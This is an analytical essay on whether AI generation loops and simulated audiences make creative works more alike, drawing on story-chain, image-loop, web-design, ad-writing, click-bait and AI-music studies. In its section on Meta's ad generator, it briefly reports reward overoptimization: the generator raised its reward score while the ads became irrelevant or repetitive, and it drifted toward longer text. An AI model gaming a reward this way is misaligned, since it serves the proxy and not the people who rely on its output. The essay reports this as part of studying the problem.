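Perez, Léger and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models*, measured the similarity of stories directly, using TF-IDF. They ran populations of ten agents for ten generations, five times per condition, with each agent writing a new story from its neighbours' stories. Stories within a generation became more alike, fastest when every agent saw everyone's work and slowest when the agents were arranged in a circle. In a separate chain of 50 agents, the stories seemed to stay similar from about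 the 14th generation to the 41st, and the word "magic" remained almost throughout. No audience scored the stories, and the researchers call these results preliminary.

### Lighthouses, cathedrals and palaces

In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025), the image generator Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture from a sentence, the model LLaVA described the picture in at most 50 words, and the description became the next prompt. The researchers ran each of 100 deliberately varied starting sentences at seven caption temperatures, which gave 700 chains of 100 rounds each. One chain began with a prime minister studying strategy documents, passed through a library, and ended in a luxurious red room.

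Hintze and colleagues embedded the final captions and sorted them into clusters. A standard rule for choosing the number of clusters gave 12, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and city streets at night. They call such pictures "visual elevator music". They also ran each of the 16 pairings of four image generators with four captioning models 40 times, and the pictures again ended up in clusters of similar images. The choice of captioning model accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how much captions changed from one round to the next, and the choice of image generator for 0.2%.

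There are reasons to be cautious about the number 12. When the researchers analysed each temperature separately, they found between 14 and 20 clusters. They take the lower number from the pooled data to mean that chains at different temperatures end with the same kinds of picture. But a collection can't contain fewer kinds of picture than one of its parts does, so the drop must come at least partly from the clustering method. Some clusters are also broad, such as landscapes and animals with dramatic lighting. And the researchers asked LLaVA for "vivid, artistic terms", which may have made storms and cathedrals more likely.

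Bridges, lone trees and rooms with three tall windows kept recurring among the 100 final pictures at one temperature, even though the pictures came from 100 different starting sentences. The points above do not explain this repetition. No simulated viewer chose these subjects, since each round produced only one picture and the next round used it.

### People who write and build with models

An early experiment suggested that using a language model can make people's work more alike, even though they choose what to accept from it. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers of short stories ideas from a model. Evaluators found these stories more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers gained most. But the stories were also more similar to one another than those by people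 working alone. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer gains by using the model but the range of stories narrows. The evaluators judged finished stories, so their opinions could not have caused the similarity.

In *One Tool, One Taste?*, Boussioux, Zhao and Cho (2026) looked for the same effect in web design. Each of their 73 graduate students built a site for a different real business, such as a taco truck, a weightlifting gym or a school in India. The course recommended Lovable, a service that turns written requests into working websites, and the grading rewarded "creative and original design that avoids generic AI aesthetics." Each student showed the site to someone from the business and a possible customer, then revised it, but no audience chose between rival designs.

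The researchers embedded a screenshot of each homepage with an image model and calculated the effective number of designs:

N = n² / Σᵢⱼ k(i, j)²

Here n is the number of sites, k(i, j) is the similarity of sites i and j, and the sum includes each site's similarity of 1 with itself. Ten identical sites would count as 1 design, and ten sites with nothing in common would count as 10. The 73 sites counted as 12.0 designs. For the businesses, with k = 1 for two of the same type and 0 otherwise, the same formula gives 21.6 types.

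Comparing these two numbers exaggerates the convergence. The second is calculated as if a café and a bakery had nothing in common, whereas almost any two web pages share something. If every pair of sites had a similarity of 0.25, close to the average of 0.23, then 73 sites would count as 13 designs, and a thousand would count as only 16. Any collection of pages with that much in common would get a similar number, whoever built them. Boussioux and colleagues acknowledge that they need sites made in other ways for comparison. They also cite research that found websites growing more alike after 2007, long before these tools existed.

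The close matches between sites are stronger evidence of sameness than the number of styles. A typical site had a similarity of 0.49 to its closest match, about twice the average, and the two most similar sites, both for IT consultancies, scored 0.86. One layout, a banner above a grid of uniform cards, appeared on 21 sites, including those of a barber and a credit-card-rewards app. In the main analysis, the type of business explained only about a fifth of the variation in style, though the clustering method produced between three and twelve styles depending on its settings.

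### Why the builders did not notice

Students couldn't know that their website was generic without seeing the other websites. They mostly saw their own, and Lovable returned only one finished design per request. A student could tell that a page suited a nail salon without learning that a classmate's gym site had the same layout.

They also rarely considered whether their designs were original. In nine recorded sessions, students made 440 spoken judgments about what the tool had produced, typically "good", "cool" or "cute", and only 15 concerned originality. They gave no spoken judgment after 14 of the 54 requests. In the eight requests that the researchers could check, students had said 38 things they wanted but typed 27 of them, and the software filled in the rest. These counts are provisional, because a language model did the first round of coding.

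In a survey, students rated the quality of their own sites at 6.1 out of 7 on average, and their share in directing the work at 67 out of 100. Neither rating had a detectable correlation with how different a site was from the others (0.13 and 0.06). Boussioux and colleagues call this "authored ignorance", although they didn't ask students how original they thought their sites were. A simulated audience that rates one advertisement at a time also lacks information about how each differs from the others, so it could give 73 near-copies equally high ratings.

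### Similar answers from competing companies

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) compared answers from different language models. In its best-known example, the researchers asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported two main clusters of answers, in which time was a river or a weaver. On other open-ended requests, repeated answers from the same model usually had an average similarity above 0.8, and different models often gave similar answers. The researchers measured similarity with embeddings, and no audience selected the answers.

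Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, checked this on the original researchers' data and on new answers from 15 models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They found one dominant idea instead of two. The river appeared in 90.2% of 2,150 original answers and weaving in 3.3%. The river appeared in 80.5% of the new answers. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested.

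Their more general objection is that a similarity above 0.8 doesn't show that two answers share an idea. Jiang and colleagues had compared the similarities they measured with those between answers to unrelated requests, which averaged about 0.1. But answers to the same request share a subject, form and length, which makes them more similar even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor, exceeded 0.8. The original answers exceeded it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests implied.

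Neither study has human answers for comparison. People might also give similar answers, since they have been comparing time to a river since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but did not use them because they suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions.

These results matter for a panel that mixes base models. When the 15 newer models used a single metaphor, it was the river 85% of the time. If a revision loop collects one metaphor from each of ten such models, and their answers are independent, all ten will be rivers about one time in five, and the panel will have no other metaphor to choose, however well it judges.

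Even when an alternative is available, it is chosen only if the panel rates it higher. A model that writes "time is a river" by default may still give a fresher metaphor a higher rating, so similar answers from models don't prove that they would rate writing similarly. But some model judges give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, and if "time is a river" is predictable to every model on the panel, they may all favor it. Using models from different companies doesn't protect against a shared default like this, and their agreement could be mistaken for independent confirmation.

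Before running a loop, a developer could test whether the models share a preference for common metaphors. Each model and a group of people would choose between common and uncommon metaphors that readers had rated equally good. If all the models chose the common ones more often than people did, adding another similar model would not correct the preference.

### What kept works varied

Changing the prompt is the simplest remedy. Schaeffer and colleagues asked the same 15 models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would produce. With the poet prompt, each model's answers varied more, and so did the answers of all 15 models taken together. It was less clear that the differences between models grew, and by one of the three measures they didn't. Among answers that could be sorted by idea, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to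 about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and far more answers couldn't be sorted. The researchers didn't check whether the new metaphors were good.

Over several generations, stories in Perez and colleagues' ten-agent populations did not grow steadily more alike when each agent was told to make its story as different as possible from those it received. Agents with a "creative" personality seemed to write more varied stories than agents with an uncreative one.

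*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that personas may also help by partly restoring the differences in knowledge that exist among people but not among copies of a model. It predicts that personas of ordinary people with varied backgrounds will do this better than personas that are merely "creative". *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) concludes that the set of personas that best represents a population need not produce the widest range of ideas, so personas that work well as an audience may not work well as writers.

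Mixing models has had less consistent results. A review, *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), lists it as a way to recover variety. But when Perez and colleagues alternated Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B in a telephone chain, the chain still had an attractor, often between those of the two models.

Human participants can have a larger effect. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) placed people, copies of GPT-4o or both on a five-by-five grid for 25 rounds. Each participant chose a neighbour's story and elaborated on it. All the networks started with the same story, about a man named John whose cat is playing with his lost key. A separate group of people rated the stories' creativity from 1 to 5, and the researchers measured diversity as one minus the average TF-IDF similarity between stories.

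| Network | Average creativity | Change in creativity | Average diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 2.48 | −0.13 | 0.823 |
| People and GPT-4o | 2.33 | +0.26 | 0.860 |
| GPT-4o only | 3.57 | +0.46 | 0.880 |

GPT-4o has the better averages, but the networks changed in different directions. Diversity fell by 0.034 in the GPT-4o network, where words such as "celestial" and "dreams" became common, and rose by 0.098 in the mixed network, which ended as the most diverse. Stories in the human network stayed close to John, his cat and his keys. Because everyone began with the same story, the diversity measure partly reflects how quickly participants abandoned it. The mixed network's stories, though more varied, were rated no more creative than those by people alone.

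In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked where in the writing process one person would help most. Each story went through a chain of six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. They compared all-human chains, all-AI chains, and AI chains with people in one role, using 427 stories. They measured diversity as the distance in meaning between stories written for the same prompt. Other people rated the stories' creativity but did not choose which ones continued.

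AI chains again produced more creative but less varied stories than human chains. When people wrote the plan and models did every later step, the stories were more varied than the all-AI ones and just as creative. When people did the revising, variety rose but creativity fell. Having people write the draft or the reviews changed variety less.

The two studies disagree about why people help keep stories varied. In Shiiku and colleagues' networks, people kept the original characters and objects, while GPT-4o discarded them. In Li and colleagues' chains, people were more likely to cut or transform parts of a story, while the models tended to preserve and embellish them. This may be because the instructions differed. Shiiku and colleagues asked everyone to elaborate on a story, while Li and colleagues included separate stages for criticism and revision.

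### What a simulated audience adds

Lighthouses and celestial dreams can spread without any simulated audience, so a claim that one narrows culture has to subtract the convergence that would have happened anyway:

effect of the audience = change in similarity with the audience − change in similarity without it

Suppose the average similarity of a set of stories rises from 0.50 to 0.70 during a revision loop. If it would have risen to 0.65 without the simulated audience, the audience accounts for only 0.05 of the 0.20 increase. An audience could even leave the stories less alike than they would have been without it. The loop in the burger experiment went back to the previous version if the simulated rating hadn't risen, and rejecting rewrites could slow the drift towards the themes a model uses most. An audience that rated clichés poorly could slow it too.

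The model's own convergence differs from model collapse, since nobody retrained the models in these chains. It varies with the model and the instructions, so a figure from one experiment can't serve as the baseline for another. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) similarly isolates this convergence in computer programs by studying a model's repeated rewriting without selection pressure.

In the chain and network experiments described here, only Shiiku and colleagues had participants choose which works continued. They did not include a network in which the choice was random, so the fall in diversity among GPT-4o's stories could come from how it chose stories, how it rewrote them, or both.

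### The missing experiment

A direct test would use the same generator with and without a simulated audience. Researchers could write 20 briefs for short stories and generate ten first drafts for each. Every draft would start three chains of 50 rounds. In each round, the generator would write five new versions of the current story, and one would go on to the next round. That version would be chosen at random in the first chain, by a panel of personas played by one model in the second, and by a panel using several base models in the third.

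The control chain should choose versions at random so that it discards as many as the other chains do. All three chains should also use the same rewriting instructions. If the generator saw the audience's comments in only two of them, the experiment couldn't separate the effect of selection from that of the comments.

This would take 600 chains and 150,000 new versions, but people would need to read only about 2,000 stories: the 200 first drafts and the survivors after 5, 20 and 50 rounds. Some readers would rate single stories. Others would see all ten stories for a brief and say how many were really different, which would also test whether the embeddings measure anything that readers notice. The analysis should treat the 20 briefs as the independent cases, because the 45 pairs among ten stories are not 45 separate pieces of evidence.

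Ratings of single stories would not be enough to show whether stories are becoming alike. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) gave people texts that had been through 100 rounds of AI rewriting and reports that readers may not notice what has changed, or may even reward it. Individual stories could therefore become better liked while the set became less varied, as in Doshi and Hauser's experiment.

In a smaller group of chains, people would choose the stories for the first ten rounds. This would test whether real readers also prefer similar stories, in which case a panel that narrows the set could be predicting their taste correctly. If only the simulated panels narrowed the set more than random choice did, the way the panels choose would be the likely cause. If the stories became equally alike in every chain, replacing the simulated audience would do little for variety, and developers would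 have to change the generator or its instructions.

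## What engagement-driven platforms show about the same loop

Social networks and streaming services have run a similar loop on real audiences for years. Creators publish, the platform measures clicks or plays and shows more people whatever scores well, and creators make more work like it. Those measurements record what real people did, whereas a simulated audience can be completely wrong about how people would respond. Creators can also test work on a simulated audience thousands of times before publishing anything.

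In both cases, a measured response stands in for value, meaning whether people are glad to have read, heard or bought something. If all the quantities are on one scale, the total error has two parts:

simulated score − value = (simulated score − real behaviour) + (real behaviour − value)

Fine-tuning a simulator on clicks can reduce its error in predicting what people click on, but not the gap between what they click on and what they value. A platform that measures real behaviour doesn't have that prediction error, so any harm from chasing clicks comes from the gap.

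### An ad writer trained on clicks

Facebook offers advertisers a tool that rewrites their text. An advertiser who enters a line about a bookshop gets several variations, which they can edit or ignore. They can run up to five versions, and Facebook favours the ones that perform best. The first version of the tool used a small Llama 2 model that imitated sample rewrites. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained that model's successor, AdLlama, on clicks.

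1. Advertisers had often tested several human-written texts with the same image, title and targeting. From these tests the researchers built about 7 million pairs and marked the text with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) as the winner.
2. A reward model learned to predict the winners, which made it a grounded audience model.
3. The generator wrote new ads, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning adjusted the generator to raise

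r(x, y) − β · KL − α · length(y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the new text and r is the reward model's score. The KL term penalizes the generator for moving far from the imitation model. The researchers added the length penalty because the generator tended to write longer and longer ads. Jung and An's click-trained headline model also gave length more weight than readers did.

The reward model picked the winner in only about 57% of unseen pairs. Jung and An's model reached 86.5%, but their test used only pairs with clearly different results, while Meta's data included ads with as few as 2,000 views. If two ads have true click rates of 3.0% and 3.3%, the better one will have the higher recorded rate only about 71% of the time after 2,000 views each. Even a model that always picked the better ad would therefore be marked wrong on about three such pairs in ten. A weak model can still be useful.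 If scores and click rates follow bell curves, 57% accuracy implies a correlation of about 0.22 between them, and choosing the highest-scoring of ten ads would yield a click rate about a third of a standard deviation higher, on average, than choosing at random.

When the generator was trained too much, the reward model's score kept rising but the ads became irrelevant or repetitive. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to overoptimization. They used a small number of human judgments and a second reward model, trained on different data, to help choose which version of the generator to release. Their evidence is an impression of the text's quality rather than a measured fall in clicks, so it doesn't show where real clicks would have peaked.

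In a trial from February to April 2024, the researchers randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or an improved imitation model. AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7%, from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%. Based on the reported standard error, the plausible range for this increase is from just under 1% to about 13%. The trial was much larger than El and Zou's comparison of sales pitches, and it recorded what people did instead of what they said they would buy. The result suggests that moderate optimization against a model of real behaviour can make that behaviour more common.

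### What the trial left out

Both groups of advertisers had a language model, so the trial doesn't show that AdLlama writes better ads than people do. Those with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations (about 19.9 each instead of 16.8) for the same number of ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. But the extra variations also gave Facebook more versions of each ad to choose from, which may explain some of the extra clicks.

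The researchers analysed clicks, views and the numbers of ads and variations. They used clicks as a stand-in for purchases, which they say are too rare to give a reliable signal. The results can't show whether people bought more, whether the ads were accurate, or whether those who clicked were pleased with what they found. If AdLlama had learned to exaggerate as El and Zou's models did, its click-through rate might have been just as high.

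Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that performance and creativity may conflict, and say that the diversity of ads across the platform matters to users, but they leave both issues to future work. They trained the generator in a single round, on data from human-written ads. They suggest that later versions could learn over repeated rounds from how model-written ads perform. That would make the trial a small version of the cultural loop, with feedback from real clicks.

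### The platform also chooses the audience

*How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to select ads and then tested them on Meta's platforms. Three models wrote 780 ads for 20 Guardian articles. Some ads addressed everyone, and others addressed men, women, people aged 18 to 24 or people aged 55 and over. The personalized ads adapted their tone, added a theme that might appeal to the group, or emphasized a suitable part of the article. GPT-4o rated every ad, with persuasiveness counting for 60% of the score. The researchers ran the top-rated ads for one article in the UK, each for three days on the same budget. The table shows how many of the people reached interacted with each version.

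| Group | Image only | General text | Adapted tone | Added theme | Selected emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 26% | 21% | 27% | 26% | 25% |
| Men | 21% | 22% | 20% | 24% | 21% |
| Aged 18–24 | 24% | 20% | 26% | 22% | 21% |
| Aged 55 and over | 13% | 19% | 14% | 20% | 19% |

El Fraihi and colleagues found no consistent gain from personalization. The only clearly significant effect was that an adapted tone reduced engagement among the oldest group. Among women and young adults, the general text that GPT-4o ranked highest also did worse than a picture without words.

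However, the test was too small to detect a gain like AdLlama's, so the two studies are compatible. With 600 people per version, close to the typical number here, and an engagement rate of 20%, two versions have to differ by about 4.5 percentage points for the result to be statistically significant. A 6.7% improvement would be only 1.3 points, and detecting it reliably would take about 14,000 people per version.

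They also share a complication because Meta decides who sees an ad. Its testing tool gives each version a separate part of the public, but within that part the delivery system favors people it predicts will respond. El Fraihi and colleagues measured this by running ads with no targeting. In a typical run, men made up 62.7% of the people who saw the picture without text, but 54.4% of those who saw it with text in a tone adapted to women. Text that emphasized what might interest young people raised their share from 40.9% to 49.1%. When the tone was meant for people over 55, their share fell from 14.1% to 8.1%.

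A new version of an ad can seem better just because different people saw it. Suppose 4% of women and 2% of men click on an ad, whatever its text says. If the share of men in the audience fell from 62.7% to 54.4%, the click rate would rise from 2.75% to 2.91%, a gain of 6%.

The advertiser still benefits from these clicks, and AdLlama's 6.7% gain may include some of them. But two texts with the same targeting settings may have reached different people, so a simulator trained on the records partly learns which wording the delivery system sends to frequent clickers. Properly randomized tests, like most of Upworthy's, avoid this problem.

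### What people click and what they say they want

El Fraihi and colleagues also showed the ads to 800 people in an online survey, 200 from each group. Men, women and young adults most often chose the general text as the most appealing, with 37% to 42% of the votes. On Meta, that text had the lowest engagement of the five versions among women and young adults, although the differences in those groups were not significant. People over 55 most often chose the ad with an added theme for their age group, but they expected others their age to prefer the version with an adapted tone, which did badly.

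A simulated panel could reproduce this survey's results perfectly and still favor a version that gets fewer clicks. Its results would also depend on whether the prompt was about what the personas liked, what similar people would like, or what they would click. A panel's results can therefore differ from click data without a simulator error, because the two may measure different things.

The difference matters more when the content is political. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a feed that put the newest tweets first. The engagement-based ranking amplified emotionally charged tweets hostile to the other political side, and users said these made them feel worse about that side. Users didn't prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected. The algorithm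 learned from real people's behaviour, so a more accurate simulation of that behaviour would not have solved the problem.

When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by users' stated preferences instead of engagement, users saw less anger and hostility, but possibly more tweets they already agreed with. An advertiser who replaces predicted clicks with predicted approval may face a similar tradeoff. Neither measure is the same as value, but a work that scores well on only one of them should be examined more closely.

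The audit compared ways of ranking tweets that people had already written. It doesn't show that anyone wrote angrier tweets because Twitter rewarded them, which is how the ranking would change a culture.

### Click-bait and the changing measure

Facebook's fight with click-bait comes closer to showing that step. In August 2014, *News Feed FYI* (El-Arini and Tang, 2014) defined click-bait as a link whose headline urges people to click without telling them much about what they will see. Such links had become prominent on Facebook because they drew many clicks, according to *Facebook continues to battle click-bait* (Segal, 2014). But *Facebook Clamps Down on ‘Clickbait’* (Kabin, 2014) reported that when the company surveyed its users, 80% of the time they preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article.

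Facebook responded by measuring how long people spent reading before they came back to Facebook. To see why this could work, suppose a teasing headline gets 3 clicks per 100 views and a plain one gets 2, but 40% of the people who click the teaser stay to read, compared with 70% for the plain headline. The teaser then gets 1.2 readers per 100 views and the plain headline gets 1.4, so counting readers instead of clicks reverses the ranking.

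The new measure didn't end the problem. Fortune (2016) reported that Facebook later began to count time spent reading inside its own feed and time spent with particular stories, then announced another change much like the one from 2014. According to Bilton (2017), the company acted again in May 2017 against headlines that exaggerate or withhold crucial details. Reading time can be gamed too, because an article that saves the answer for its last paragraph may hold readers longer than one that gives it at the top.

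These reports don't include counts of how many publishers changed their headlines, or dates for when they did. The evidence that creators adapted is indirect. The style that the ranking rewarded was popular, and Facebook repeatedly tried to discourage it. Newspapers used teasing headlines long before Facebook existed, so the ranking can at most have made them more common.

### What a click-trained simulator inherits

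Facebook's 2014 change falls within the period the Upworthy archive covers, so a model trained on those clicks learned from readers at a time when click-bait flourished. Training corrected Qwen's mistaken preference for question marks, but a model can't learn from click records alone that a reader felt cheated.

Such a model could predict every click correctly and still fill a revision loop with clickbait. Suppose 5% of a pool of headlines are teasers, and a teaser beats a plain headline in 60% of comparisons, with both real and simulated readers. If the loop pairs headlines and copies the winners, as in the question-mark example, teasers reach 25% of the pool after ten rounds and 71% after twenty. Because the simulation matches real readers here, the error comes entirely from choosing clicks as the target.

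Platforms can discover such a mistake because people hide posts, complain, answer surveys or leave. Facebook's 80% figure came from asking users. A simulated audience can include these reactions only if somebody has recorded them and the developer uses them in training. Optimization against a simulated audience can also run for twenty rounds before any real reader can complain. If the platform changes its ranking, the simulator keeps predicting success under the old rules until someone retrains it.

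Behavioural records are a useful correction to a prompted panel, but the developer should choose records of what people do after the click. For an advertisement, these might show whether buyers keep what they bought, and for a story, whether readers finish it and look for another by the same writer. Such events are rarer than clicks and give noisier training data, which is why Meta settled for clicks.

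### AI-made music: many uploads, few listeners

Streaming services are receiving machine-made music in bulk. The French service Deezer received nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in June 2026, more than half of all new music on peak days. In April it had reported 75,000 a day, or 44%, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Over half of all new uploads to Deezer are AI*. *Apple Music's Big AI Test* (Barmack, 2026) reports that about a third of new uploads to Apple Music are AI-made.

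People listen to very little AI-generated music. It accounts for less than 0.5% of listening at Apple Music and 1% to 3% of streams at Deezer. Deezer's figure overstates the audience, because the company found that up to 85% of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, according to Wendel (2026) in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. If 85% still are, genuine listening to AI tracks makes up 0.15% to 0.45% of Deezer's streams. According to an internal Apple memo reported in El Colombiano's *La música con IA no domina*, 65% of songs from AI music platforms had never been played.

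Uploads alone are therefore no evidence that taste has changed, but the small audience for AI music doesn't prove that people dislike it. Deezer excludes the AI tracks it detects from its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists, and by August 2026 it had excluded more than 42 million. A new track also competes with decades of familiar songs, and most people who upload AI music have no fans or publicity. In a blind test that Deezer commissioned in 2025, 97% of participants couldn't tell two AI songs from a real one, so many listeners who avoid AI music may be reacting to its origin instead of its sound.

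Spotify has better evidence of dislike. In October 2026 it announced that it had dropped 50 million tracks of "slop and spam" from its recommendations that year. According to Engadget's *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem* (2026), the company had found a clear pattern of listeners skipping, ignoring or rejecting these tracks. Here, engagement data worked against cheap machine-made content. Simulated listeners would not have revealed this dislike if they politely heard every song to the end, much as Chen's simulated parents went on asking about the price.

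The category combines AI music with other kinds of spam, though, and some AI acts do find an audience. Engadget mentions Breaking Rust, which topped a Billboard download chart in 2025 and has around 700,000 monthly listeners on Spotify.

Spotify also reported that tracks very likely made by AI were ten times more likely to get fewer than 1,000 streams in a year, according to Daily Sabah's *Spotify blocks over 50M AI-generated, spam tracks from recommendations*. This figure is harder to interpret. A probability can't exceed 100%, so at most 10% of the comparison tracks can have had so few streams. That seems low for songs by unknown musicians, which would be the fairest comparison. A direct test of taste would recommend new songs by unknown musicians and by AI systems to randomly chosen listeners, without labels, then compare how often they skip and save each kind.

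### Exposure, attitudes and training data

Many people have AI music in their collections without knowing it. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74% of streaming users thought they had none in their playlists. Of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% had at least one AI track.

That figure could occur even if very little music were AI-made. If 1 track in 500 were AI-made and the tracks were spread evenly, a collection of about 420 songs would have a 57% chance of containing one. A detector that wrongly flagged 1 human song in 500 would produce the same result with no AI music. The new subscribers and the survey respondents were also different people, so the two percentages don't show how many individuals were mistaken.

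Americans' attitudes toward AI music have hardened, when they should be softening if exposure made people fonder of it. The share who call AI a valuable tool for musicians fell by 17 points in a year to 37%, and the share who expect it to reduce creativity rose by 4 points to 69%. But these answers concern the idea of AI music, and someone who objects to the idea may still get used to the sound. To measure that, researchers would have to play people unlabelled songs before and after months of listening.

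Unpopular uploads could still affect the cultural loop through training data. A developer who samples every new track equally would get a dataset that is up to half machine-made, while one who samples in proportion to streams would get a dataset that is 1% to 3% machine-made. In the earlier example of story endings, a judge who favours hopeful ones raises their share from 50% to 56% when half of each round is human work, but barely changes it when 97% is human. Deezer's plan to delete AI tracks that nobody has streamed for six months would reduce AI music's share of the catalogue.

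Listening data has a different flaw, because play counts depend partly on what a service recommends. If a service never recommends AI music, those songs will get few plays, and a model trained on its data may treat the low counts as evidence that listeners dislike how the songs sound. A simulated audience built on this data would then underrate human songs that sound similar.

### Votes on a network of agents

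On Moltbook, a site modelled on the forum Reddit and launched in January 2026, AI agents post, comment and vote. It may show what machine audiences reward when left to themselves. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that 53.9% of posts and 97.3% of comments received no upvotes, while the most popular post received 7,858. Downvotes were rare, amounting to 0.6% of upvotes.

These figures show how agents distribute their votes, but not which kinds of writing they vote for. A few posts could collect thousands of votes because agents share a taste, because they copy early votes as Music Lab's visitors did, or because people told their agents to vote. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) warns that researchers can't tell whether an account is autonomous, directed by a person or operated by one. So the votes can't yet be used as evidence of machine taste. To get that evidence, researchers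 would have to show agents the same posts in random order, with the vote counts hidden, and compare the agents' choices with people's.

### Would the works have become alike anyway?

Platforms, templates and the imitation of hits could make works more alike even without generative models. Boussioux and colleagues cite research that found websites becoming more alike after 2007. In the Music Lab experiment, showing people what others had downloaded concentrated success on fewer songs. If advertisements look more alike in 2026 than in 2020, simulated audiences are only one possible cause, probably a recent and minor one, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effect from the others.

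Meta's trial assigned advertisers at random, unlike such a comparison. Its researchers could measure how similar ads from different advertisers in the same trade, such as restaurants, were within the group that had AdLlama and within the group that had the imitation model. Fashions, seasons and changes to Facebook's ranking would affect both groups alike, so a difference between them would suggest that training on clicks caused it. Both groups had an AI writer, so measuring the effect of AI writing itself would require a third group without the tool. Advertisers also copy successful ads from rivals in the other group, which would make the measured difference smaller than the true effect.
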